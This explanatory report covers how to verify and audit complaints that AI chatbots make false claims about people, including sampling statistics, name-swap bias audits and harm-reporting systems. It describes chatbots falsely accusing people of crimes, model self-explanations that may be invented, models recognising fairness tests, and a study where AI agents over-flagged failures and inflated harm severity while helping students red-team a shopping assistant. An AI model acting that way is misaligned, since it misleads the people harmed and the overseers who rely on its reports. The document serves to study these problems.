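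### False, outdated or a matter of opinion

Most outputs contain several claims, and a verifier has to check each one. According to Keene's complaint, an AI Overview stated in September 2026 that he had received a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. Keene denies in the complaint that he ever faced a weapons charge. Marking the whole statement true or false would not show that the dispute is about the weapons charge.

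Cited sources need checking too. Keene also alleges that Google cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving a life sentence, and that the article contained no such claim. Anyone can check what the article contained, because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles. Ordinary web pages change without leaving a public history, so the person reporting should save a copy.

Some false claims are hard to disprove. An official certificate can show that Tarrow has no convictions, but there is no equivalent document to show that she has never been accused of anything. If an answer includes the claim that several colleagues have accused her of theft, and the group searches for the accusations without finding any, "no evidence found" is a more accurate verdict than "false".

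Other claims were once true but are now out of date. Staufer and colleagues note that people may have several employers or homes at once and that facts about them change. If a chatbot gives Tarrow's previous address, the group should record when she moved, because the developer may be able to trace the error to an old page. The new tenants could also be harmed if someone angry with Tarrow goes there. If the chatbot gives her current address, the harm is worse because the information is accurate.

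The group can check the facts given to support a judgment, but it can't verify the judgment itself. Staufer and colleagues give the example "Anna's father was a good cook", which combines a fact about a family with an opinion. Suppose a chatbot describes Tarrow as an unreliable reporter whose newspaper has retracted five of her articles. The group can't verify "unreliable", but it can count the retractions. If there were none, it can report that the stated reason for the judgment is false.

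### Why a failed reproduction does not refute a report

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so it would be a mistake for a developer who receives Tarrow's report to close the case after asking the chatbot about her and getting one harmless answer.

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, drawing each at random according to its probability. Suppose that after "In 2019 she" the model gives "covered" a probability of 85% and "was" 15%. Each word influences the ones after it, so if the model draws "covered", the sentence will probably describe a trial, but if it draws "was", the sentence may end with a conviction.

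Developers can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely word every time, but its answers can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *GYROval* (2026). Servers process many people's requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change the calculation. When the company used software that removed this effect, all 1,000 answers were the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation hardly affects probabilities close to 0 or 1 but affects those between 0.2 and 0.8 much more. A false claim is therefore most likely to appear in some answers and not others when the model gives it a probability in that middle range.

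*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) adds reasons other than random word choice why a system's answers can vary, including new model versions, stored memories and live web pages. A tester can sometimes repeat the random choices by fixing the "seed", the number that starts the random-number generator, but this doesn't stop a web page from changing. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce different outputs over time and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help developers track changes. People who use the ordinary chat window don't normally see this fingerprint.

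Some of these differences make a clean result more likely after a complaint. Tarrow's own account may have stored that she is a court reporter. The company may have blocked the accusation, or news of her complaint may now appear in the search results. As in Bernklau's case, the improvement may not last.

### How many runs are enough

Because answers vary randomly, the group asks the same question many times and counts the results. Before starting, it fixes the question ("Who is Ines Tarrow?"), the settings and the number of runs. It uses a new account with memory off and starts a new conversation for each run, so that no answer can influence the next.

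The verifier decides in advance to count an answer as a hit if it is recognisably about the reporter and claims that a court convicted her of a crime. The exact wording shouldn't matter because it can vary between answers. Keene's complaint, for example, alleges that one summary mentioned a life sentence, another described a career as a "drug/gun dealer" and a third used the label "kingpin".

With search off, three of 20 answers are hits, or 15%. Because there are only 20 runs, the true rate could be quite different, and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. There would be less than a 2.5% chance of getting three or more hits if the true rate were below 3%, or of getting three or fewer if it were above 38%.

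The group leaves the neighbour's answer out of the count because people report outputs that are bad, so the output behind a complaint is always a hit. If a fault affects one answer in 10,000, somebody will eventually get that answer and complain, and four fresh runs will almost certainly be clean. Counting the original would give a rate of one in five, which is 2,000 times the true rate. The group also excludes the false answer that Tarrow got herself, because that answer helped them decide to test with search off.

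With search on, the group gets no hits in 60 runs. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If a fault has rate p, the chance of seeing no hits in n runs is:

P(no hits) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the reported problem occurs in 5% of runs, the chance of 60 clean runs is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Sixty clean runs are therefore barely compatible with a rate near 5%. As an approximation, n clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n.

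Search seems to make a difference. If it made none, all three hits would fall among the 20 runs without search only about 1.4% of the time. Pooling the results would give three hits in 80, or just under 4%, which is not the rate in either setting.

Rarer faults need many more runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 2% fault at least once, the group would need:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

That takes 149 runs. An auditor who does only 20 would miss the fault about two times in three. A fault that appears in 2% of answers is still serious for the subject. If 500 people ask about Tarrow in a year, about ten of them will read that she is a criminal.

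These calculations assume that the runs are independent and the rate is constant. They cover only random variation for one question, one version and one set of settings. The three hits do, however, make it very unlikely that the neighbour forged the screenshot.

### Asking the model to explain itself

The counts don't show why the chatbot links Tarrow to embezzlement, so she asks it. The chatbot apologises and says it confused her with the defendant in a trial she covered. This explanation may well be right, but it is weak evidence of the cause.

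Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that models' explanations of their own answers are very convincing but may not describe what happened inside the model. A model generates an explanation as it generates any other text, with no access to the process behind the earlier answer, and it may invent a reason as it may invent a fact. It also tends to agree with the user, so if Tarrow asks "Did you mix me up with the treasurer?", she is asking another leading question. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that changing how a situation was framed altered models' descriptions of their own state, even though the state had not changed.

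There is also evidence that explanations contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted what it would decide in a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

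NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, NSG is 25%, because the explanation removed a quarter of the errors. The models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that these models have some knowledge of themselves.

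But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve into the men.

The results offer only limited support for the chatbot's explanation to Tarrow. The models in the experiment explained decisions based on facts in the prompt. Her chatbot could explain where the embezzlement claim came from only if it had information about its own training, and Mayne and colleagues did not test whether models have that. If she asks in a new conversation or after an update, the answer may also come from a different version of the system than the one that made the claim.

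Such explanations have already reached the courts. Robby Starbuck, the conservative activist who brought the Delaware case, alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and to having an engineered political bias. Google argues that the user figure is unreliable because most of his complaint is about the AI's failure to tell the truth. The judge allowed the case to continue. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes her as unwilling to rule out, before the parties exchange evidence, that the AI "can review and understand its own programming". A chatbot can't count the people it has misinformed unless somebody connects it to usage records, and the company's logs would be much better evidence of the number.

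Tarrow can still use the chatbot's explanation as a clue. If the chatbot confuses her with defendants whose trials she covered, it should attribute other defendants' crimes to her when asked about their trials. The group can test that without trusting the explanation.

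## How to compare the subject's treatment with that of similar people

Three accusations in 20 runs show that the chatbot links Ines Tarrow to a crime, but not whether it treats other people the same way. It might falsely accuse everyone now and then, or only court reporters, or only her. A complaint about a refused loan depends entirely on that comparison.

Social scientists use audit studies to test whether similar people are treated differently. They send out matched applications that differ in one trait and compare the outcomes. An auditor can investigate a complaint about a model in the same way, using a matched comparison that applies the same test to the subject and to people or names that differ from the subject in one chosen respect.

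### Résumés with the names changed

In early audit studies, researchers sent pairs of people, one Black and one white, to apply for the same job. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) describe two weaknesses of this design. An employer may notice other differences between the two applicants, no matter how carefully researchers match their height, clothes and manner. The applicants also know what the study is for, which may affect how they behave.

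Fictitious applicants avoid both problems. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They sent most employers two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each of these pairs, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. Résumés with white names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45%. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

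Their results also show why a single rejection is weak evidence. For 83% of the adverts, none of the invented applicants got a call, so a Black applicant who heard nothing had most likely applied to an employer who called none of the others either. Employers favoured the white names in 8.4% of cases and the Black names in 3.5%.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a scale large enough to compare companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large firms, aiming for 125 jobs per firm and four Black-white pairs per job. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of about 25%. The 20% of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

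Kline and colleagues could not detect any effect of the particular first name within each race and sex. Employers seem to have reacted to the group that a name suggested. A language model's output can also depend on the individual name, because its training data may include text about someone who has it.

### Ways to audit an algorithm

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, adapted the audit study to internet platforms and set out five designs:

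| Design | What the auditor does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm | Code alone rarely reveals how a system behaves with real data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects their ordinary results | Memories are unreliable, and nothing is randomised |
| Scraping audit | Sends automated queries and records the answers | It may break the platform's terms or computer-misuse law |
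| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users with chosen traits | It carries the same legal risk and feeds false data to the platform |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as testers | It costs more |

They favoured the crowdsourced audit, partly because a hired person could probably do legally what a program could not. A later list by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, adds the API audit, which uses the interface a company provides for other people's software. Many tests of language models now work this way.

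A user audit collects evidence like the neighbour's screenshot of the claim about Tarrow, which records what one person saw in ordinary use. Sandvig and colleagues warn that individual trial and error can reveal some harms but can't give a broad picture of a system that personalises its results. Getting that picture requires someone to control what changes between queries.

### From a complaint to an experiment

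The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney ran an early version of such a test in 2013, comparing the adverts Google showed for her name with those for names such as Kristen Lindquist. According to teaching slides by Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, the adverts were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names.

Suppose a Black applicant believes that a bank's model refused him a loan because of his race. With access to the model, an auditor could turn his complaint into an experiment:

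1. Copy the application exactly and fix the outcome to be measured, the names and the number of runs in advance.
2. Change only the name, using several Black and several white names.
3. Send every version in random order, each in a new session.
4. Repeat each version, because answers vary.
5. Compare the decisions on otherwise identical applications.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) show that an apparent gap between groups can come largely from differences in their applications. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loans and emergency medicine. In one follow-up, Black names appeared to do worse by 0.32 points, but the two groups of names had been on different applications. The gap shrank to 0.01 when they corrected for this.

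When models ranked four candidates side by side, those at the top of the input list gained 0.11 places, an effect about as large as any demographic one in the study, and possibly larger. The models also ranked four applications as equal every time if they were identical except for the name. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness. It is safer to send applications one at a time, or to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality.

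Running the same profile many times doesn't make up for testing only a few names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes 216 versions of a start-up founder's profile, each run 25 times, but with only three names for each combination of gender and origin. If one of those names has an unusual association, every run with that name will reproduce it.

The result of the experiment can point to three kinds of fault:

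| Who is affected | The refused loan | The accusation against Tarrow |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The model refuses the application under every name | The chatbot accuses all kinds of people, even invented ones |
| A group | It refuses more often under Black names | It accuses court reporters but not other journalists |
| One person | It refuses only under the applicant's own name | It accuses only Tarrow |

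If the model refuses the loan under every name, the applicant's finances may be too weak. If it refuses only under his own name, that suggests another cause, such as the model confusing him with a fraudster. Equal treatment doesn't excuse a false accusation, because the chatbot's claim about Tarrow would be just as false if it accused everyone.

### What name audits of language models have found

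The best-known early audit of language models is *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024), from Stanford Law School. The researchers asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer that person for a used bicycle. They combined 40 names with 42 prompts and repeated each combination 100 times, for 168,000 answers. Names associated with white men generally got the best results and names associated with Black women the worst. Adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as the estimated value of a car, removed most of the gaps, but adding descriptive details sometimes widened them.

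Newer models behave differently. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applicants who differed only in name. Most pairs received the same decision twice and so reveal nothing about race. The gap comes from the pairs that the model split:

gap = (b − c) / n

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a callback, c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and n is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

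Vohra and Ravikiran found even less. They made 36 planned comparisons between groups across 40,726 requests, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They also planted artificial biases to test their method. It reliably recovered the large ones but not the smallest, so they could have missed a small real bias.

These results concern names, and a model may respond differently to other signs of race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested models with the user's race signalled by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Across 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, names produced little or no average gap between Black and white users, but dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In legal advice from GPT-5.2,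 some cues suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage.

A person who complains about a model should therefore test the cue that the model received. For example, someone who wrote to a chatbot in African American English learns little from an audit that changes a name from Emily to Lakisha.

Explicit labels also produced large differences in a study of agents, systems that make decisions and carry out tasks for a user. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, genders and political views. The 20 characters in each group chose between two actions in everyday situations. The researchers measured the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of choosing an action. In one situation, 25% of very conservative characters chose to complete the census online,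 compared with 100% of characters in every other political group.

Alexander and colleagues collected 506 such cases. When they reran 306 of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in the same order in 92.8% and 94.1% of cases, respectively. But they had deliberately searched for disparities. If a scenario produced no significant difference, GPT-5.4 could replace it up to three times, and the significance tests do not correct for those attempts. The collection therefore shows where bias can appear but doesn't measure how common it is. GPT-5.4 also wrote the characters' backgrounds and preferences, so the groups may have differed in more than the label.

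The researchers then asked 500 people which of two cases more deserved review, and collected 8,010 choices. When two participants compared the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some dismissed a disparity because it fitted their own stereotypes. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful, but another found it realistic. A crowd can help find biased outputs, but its votes are a poor way to decide whose complaint deserves attention.

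### Names that match for people but not for models

Every name audit assumes that the names differ only in what they suggest about a person's group. This assumption was already doubtful in audits of human employers, because names also suggest age and social class. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of agents in hiring, lending and medicine, acknowledges that its names mix race with social class. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found that six models also favoured older and more popular names.

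Names can also differ in a way that people can't see, because language models split text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. A model may read "Emily" as one token but "Emilee" as two, "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined nearly half a million first names using the tokenizers (the programs that split the text) of 12 models. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12.

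Among 7,469 common names, 47.2% of those associated with white people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. The share was highest for white men's names (64.8%) and lowest for Black women's (12.1%). Differences in name frequency and length explained only part of the gap.

To find out whether this matters, Nayeem and Rafiei built a method called NAMETRACE. They formed 200 pairs of names, one a single token and the other two or three. Both names in a pair came from the same racial and gender group and were similar in frequency, length and other observable features. They put each name into a prompt, such as an assessment for a fellowship, and read the probabilities of various adjectives from inside the model before it answered:

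S = Σ P(a) · w(a)

P(a) is the probability of adjective a, and w(a) is its weight for the task. For a fellowship, the weights are +5.00 for "excellent", +0.94 for "promising" and −3.13 for "lacking". Half of the pairs were used to set up the test, and the results come from the other half. Averaged over three small models, single-token names scored higher by 0.131 for fellowships, 0.072 for hiring and 0.051 for lending. They also scored 0.059 higher for medical concern, where words such as "worried" count as positive.

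The differences are small on this scale and may not appear in the final answer. One of the three models showed the opposite pattern for lending, and the average gaps for hiring and medical concern reversed at the point of output. The study also doesn't prove that tokens cause the differences, because a single-token name may also have appeared more often in the model's training data, which nobody outside the company can check. It does show that two names can be well matched socially and still differ inside the model.

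Auditors can correct for this by also matching names on their number of tokens, using the tokenizer of the model under test. But if a model treats Black women worse partly because it splits their names into several tokens, comparing only single-token names removes that part of the harm from the result. An auditor should therefore run the test with ordinary names to measure how the group fares, and again with token-matched names to help explain why.

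### Tarrow's rank among 51 names

The consumer group picks 50 local journalists who cover subjects other than crime. They have published about as much as Tarrow, and their names split into the same number of tokens as hers. The group asks "Who is …?" about each journalist 20 times, with search off, and counts claims of a criminal conviction. None of the 50 draws as many as Tarrow, who drew three.

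Suppose nothing about Tarrow's name made accusations more likely. Each of the 51 names would then have the same chance of coming top, so the probability that it would be hers is at most one in 51. In general:

p = (1 + k) / (1 + m)

Here m is the number of comparison names and k is the number that draw at least as many accusations as the subject. With m = 50 and k = 0, p is 1/51, or about 0.02, which is the lowest value possible with 50 names. Adding names makes a stronger result possible, since p can be as low as 1/1,000 with 999 names.

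Anybody can run this test, so a p of 0.02 is less convincing than it looks for one person. If a million unaffected people ran it, about 20,000 could come top by chance, each with a printout much like Tarrow's. Ties would lower that number, because many people would share a score of zero. Someone who tried 50 unrelated accusations on their own name could have up to a 63% chance of coming top for at least one.

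A fresh test filters out most of these accidents. Suppose that 100 people in the million really are affected and, generously, that the test always detects them. Everyone who comes top repeats it with new runs and 50 new names:

| Tests passed | Unaffected people left | Affected people left | Share who are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | about 19,600 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Two | about 380 | 100 | 21% |
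| Three | about 8 | 100 | 93% |

The second test has to use the same question and the same definition of an accusation as the first. If people can change either one after seeing the results, they are more likely to find a difference by chance. The first comparison began after Tarrow's own 20 runs were finished, so an update to the chatbot in between could have caused the difference. In the repeat, the group can correct this flaw by shuffling her name in with the others.

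Kline and colleagues faced the same problem when they tested 108 companies for discrimination. If none had discriminated, a 5% threshold would still have flagged about five. They instead limited the expected share of false positives among the companies they named. They identified 23 that appeared to discriminate against Black applicants, about one of which could be a mistake.

Tarrow has a stronger case than a typical member of the million. The neighbour's screenshot showed a specific accusation before the group ran any tests, so she did not search for whichever test made her stand out.

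### A real biography has no twin

The loan experiment works because the applicant's finances are written out, so an auditor can hold them constant. Even there, an invented applicant has no credit history for the bank to look up. The question "Who is Ines Tarrow?" includes no facts to hold constant, and changing the name also changes everything the model may have learned about the person. Salinas and colleagues left "Denzel Washington" off their list of names because the actor's fame would have affected the answers.

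No other journalist has Tarrow's fifteen years of articles, her coverage of the 2019 embezzlement trial and her name. Comparing her with the 50 other names can show that her result is unusual among local journalists, but not which of the many differences between her and them caused it.

The group can narrow down the cause by keeping her name and changing one detail. For example, it could ask about "Ines Tarrow, the court reporter" and "Ines Tarrow, the gardening columnist". If the accusations appeared only with the first description, her work would be a more likely cause than her name. But the words "court reporter" might bring crime into the answer for anyone, so the group would have to try the same descriptions with other names.

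None of the 50 journalists covers the courts, so the comparison also doesn't show whether the chatbot confuses court reporters in general with the defendants they write about. The group could run the same test on 50 court reporters' names, but this would generate criminal allegations about people who had not asked for a test, and the group would need their help to find out which allegations were false. It can first check whether any of these reporters have already complained.

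## How reports are collected: user audits, incident databases and standing reporting systems

The consumer group wants to know whether other court reporters have complained about the chatbot, but there is no single place to look. Tarrow's complaint is in a folder on the group's computer. Other complaints are in social media posts, databases of news stories and the company's own files, which outsiders can't read.

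Researchers, campaigners and governments have built several kinds of system for collecting reports. These systems differ in who can submit a report, what it contains, whether anyone checks it and what happens next.

### Users who go looking for faults

In some early audits, people organised themselves. Twitter users who suspected that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces over Black ones tested it on various pictures, posted the results and disputed each other's evidence. In 2021 Shen and colleagues named this "everyday algorithm auditing". Dai and colleagues point out that Shen's team studied cases already prominent on social media.

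In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) examined how people find such faults. They watched 23 people search Google Images for harmful results, then had them keep a 14-day diary of harmful behaviour in any algorithm they used. The diaries produced 160 reports with evidence. Participants' own experience of prejudice largely guided where they searched, and experts without that experience might have looked elsewhere. Money doesn't fully explain their effort, because the researchers paid for at most six reports per person, or 138 in all, and participants submitted at least 22 without pay.

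However, one person can't judge thousands of outputs. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with IndieLabel, a tool for auditing Perspective API, which publishers use to find toxic comments. The auditor rates about 20 comments. IndieLabel combines these ratings with other people's ratings from Perspective's training data to predict how the auditor would rate all the other comments. It then identifies topics where Perspective's ratings differ from the predicted ones.

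According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), 17 people without technical training found the same sorts of problems as experts had, plus some new ones. For example, Perspective, a tool that detects toxic comments, flagged slurs that minorities had reclaimed. An audit took about half an hour because each person rated only 20 comments and software predicted their other ratings. This works because people who agree about 20 comments tend to agree about others. It would not work for facts about individuals, such as whether someone has a criminal conviction.

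### WeAudit: from a hunch to a usable report

People often sense that an output is wrong but can't explain why. Deng, Wang and colleagues saw this in *WeAudit* (2025) when they asked 11 people to test an image generator. One noticed that all the pictures of "poor people" showed the same style of dress, but was unsure how to describe the problem. Seven professionals who work on AI products told the researchers they needed reports to explain what the user saw, why it was harmful and to whom.

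The researchers then built a website, WeAudit, that guides users through an audit:

1. The user enters two prompts and compares the resulting images side by side.
2. A sidebar stores earlier prompts and images, so the user can go back to them.
3. A user who runs out of ideas can open examples from expert audits or see which topics other users have neglected.
4. To report a harm, the user describes the output, the harm and the people affected, and what a corrected output would look like.
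5. Other people discuss the report in a forum and rate how clear and reasonable it is.

In a trial, 45 students at a US university used WeAudit on the image generator Stable Diffusion and submitted 164 reports. In 74% of the reports, students compared the results of different prompts. One student found nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until the student saw them next to those of "Indian people", which were noticeably better in quality.

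Students using WeAudit tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report. WeAudit logged these attempts, which most collections of complaints don't record, so a developer can tell whether a fault appeared at once or only after a long search.

Students who opened more of the expert examples found more harms per prompt, but they often submitted variations on what they had just seen. Race and gender together made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. If ten users of such a site report the same kind of bias, they may all have been following the same suggestion.

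The researchers had 84 other people check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. This measures how clearly the reporters explained the harm, not whether it was real. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood a report that most checkers did not. The researchers suspect these reporters belonged to minorities with few members among the checkers.

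Ten professionals who evaluate generative AI found the results useful. Several wanted to prioritize faults that had surprised other users, and one explained that such a fault would get a reaction if somebody posted it on Twitter. Deng and colleagues object that this priority serves the company's reputation rather than the people affected.

All these tools are designed for individual auditors, but some harms fall on a whole community. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 22 public-school educators in Hawai'i. One of their examples is a ChatGPT answer about Captain Cook that left out the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. The researchers argue that communities should audit such answers together and decide who takes part. A reporting system can allow for this by accepting reports from organisations as well as individuals.

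### Which parts of an audit AI can do

Auditing is slow, and AI agents could do some of the work. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) adapted WeAudit's workflow so that people and agents could work together, in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*. One agent suggests prompts, another flags possible failures and a third drafts the report. The human auditor chooses which prompts to send, decides how to follow up each answer and approves the report. A fourth agent groups the finished reports for the developer, whose staff decide which ones matter.

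In their test, 71 students tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave, for 12 minutes with the agents' help and 12 minutes without it. The average success rate was 14.2% with the agents and 4.0% without them. Even the prompts that students wrote themselves succeeded more often when the agents were available (12.9%, compared with 4.4%), perhaps because the students had learned from the suggestions. But 35 of the 71 students found no misbehavior with or without the agents.

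The agents helped the students' judgment much less. The failure-spotting agent flagged 275 of the 310 answers, although only 51 of the 310 attempts counted as successful attacks. Students nevertheless chose the same type of failure as the agent in 264 of the 275 cases. They also submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it".

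People who have been harmed may also want help writing a report, and a good AI draft could save them a lot of effort. But the AI agent may add a claim or exaggerate the harm, and the person may not correct it. Students rated 43% of cases as high or critical in severity with help from AI agents and 14% without it. A collector of reports should therefore keep the person's own account next to the AI's draft.

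In addition to a list of failures, four professionals who reviewed the system needed to know what the auditors had tested without finding a fault and how to repeat a successful attack after a repair. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents themselves.

### Databases of news events

The best-known public collections of AI harms consist mostly of news events. The AI Incident Database contains more than 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources, as Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues note in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses language models to gather incidents from news outlets around the world and contains over 17,000 of them. AIAAIC, an independent repository, also collects publicly reported incidents and controversies.

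The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a US campaigning organisation, collects first-hand accounts instead. Anyone who knows of a harm, bias or success involving AI can fill in the form on its *Harm Report* page, where every question is optional. AJL promises people who believe AI has harmed them a reply within 48 hours on weekdays and 72 hours at weekends. It uses the accounts for campaigning and refers people who want legal advice to the American Civil Liberties Union.

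The consumer group can use these collections to find precedents, such as Bernklau's case, in which another company's chatbot made a similar mistake. But the group can't use them to estimate how often Tarrow's chatbot falsely accuses people, because the entries record events that reached the news and may involve any AI system.

Many entries in incident databases don't describe an error by a model. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, where the harm was the use itself, whether or not the software identified people correctly. Entries also vary enormously in scale. A single entry may cover a false claim about one journalist or a faulty update that reaches hundreds of millions of users.

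Even a simple count of entries can mislead. Suppose a database has ten entries about chatbot A and two about chatbot B. If A has ten times as many users, B has twice as many entries per user. Even the per-user comparison is fair only if journalists noticed the same share of each chatbot's errors. They are more likely to notice an error when the victim is a journalist, like Bernklau, or is well known, like the radio host Walters or the musician MacIsaac. A false claim about someone who is neither, such as a bus driver, is unlikely to appear in the news.

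### Complaints that people post online

Social media contains complaints that no journalist has written about. Rowe and colleagues collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a Gemini model to filter them, which selected 575,000 as being about harm from AI. The model also summarized each selected post and sorted the posts into 12 categories and 47 subcategories that it had derived from them.

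This is much faster than waiting for news reports. Posts from people grieving for a lost AI companion surged within days of OpenAI replacing GPT-4o in August 2025, and again when it retired the model for good in February 2026. The collection also includes reports of harm to people who were not using the AI, such as patients whose doctors had entered their details into AI tools without consent.

The model's selection was fairly rough. The published accuracy figures imply that, in a check of 100 posts, 35 of the 50 the model had selected were about harm from AI, and so was one of the 50 it had rejected. About 30% of the 575,000 selected posts, or some 170,000, may therefore not be about harm from AI.

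Rowe and colleagues estimated the model's recall at 97% because it caught 35 of the 36 relevant posts in the sample. But the sample had equal numbers of selected and rejected posts, whereas in the full collection the model rejected about nine posts for every one it selected. If one in 50 of the roughly five million rejected posts was relevant, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts, and its recall was closer to 80%. That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on the one relevant post the model missed in the sample.

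Nobody checked whether the events in the posts had happened, and the researchers treat the posts as noisy signals that need following up. Frustration with products was the most common category, with 45% of posts. Over 70% of posts were about harm to the person posting, so people who don't know what a chatbot has claimed about them are largely missing. None of the 47 subcategories is specifically for false accusations against real people, so a post like Bernklau's would probably end up under factual errors, along with wrong dates and invented book titles.

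### Settling single cases or looking for patterns

In the United States, anyone can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about a bank or lender. The bureau passes the complaint to the company, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that has come from patterns in them. The bureau designed the system to settle individual cases, though it could also have used it to look for patterns.

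The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by two US health agencies, collects reports to detect possible vaccine side effects, not to get treatment for the people affected. One report of a fever after a vaccination proves very little, because people get fevers anyway. Analysts therefore look for symptoms that appear unusually often in reports about a particular vaccine, then investigate further. They first detected several side effects this way.

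Tarrow needs something from both designs. She wants the company to correct its chatbot, and somebody has to compare many reports to find out whether the chatbot also accuses other court reporters. A system for person-specific harms should send each report to the developer for a response and keep a copy for analysis.

In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. The study found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

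The other project, FairFare, collects pay data from drivers for ride-hailing apps. It calculates average pay and how far drivers are underpaid. Dai and colleagues report that the figures helped drivers organise and directly affected legislation. In both projects, many people already suspected the problem, but a company could dismiss any one person's case as an exception.

Both projects measured something chosen in advance, so RegretsReporter would not have discovered it if YouTube had been showing viewers' home addresses. Outside projects also tend to run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension once praised as a model of this kind of audit, no longer exists.

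### A standing system for one model

In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report for flaws in AI systems. The paper includes a worksheet for the person reporting, a sample workflow and a survey of existing ways to disclose flaws, according to Dai and colleagues. The approach resembles a bug bounty, in which a software company pays outsiders for finding security holes. In both, someone reports a fault and the company deals with that fault.

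Aggregated individual reporting (AIR), the framework that Dai and colleagues propose, can use the same kind of report but does more with it. An AIR system has three parties:

- The evaluated system is the particular AI product that the reports are about.
- The affected population is everybody who may submit a report, which can include people who don't use the product.
- The administrator collects the reports and decides what to do about them.

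It also has three components: people report their individual experiences, the administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and the administrator acts when the combined reports meet a given condition. For example, a charity could collect reports about a bank's loan model and begin preparing a discrimination case if one group of applicants seemed to be doing worse.

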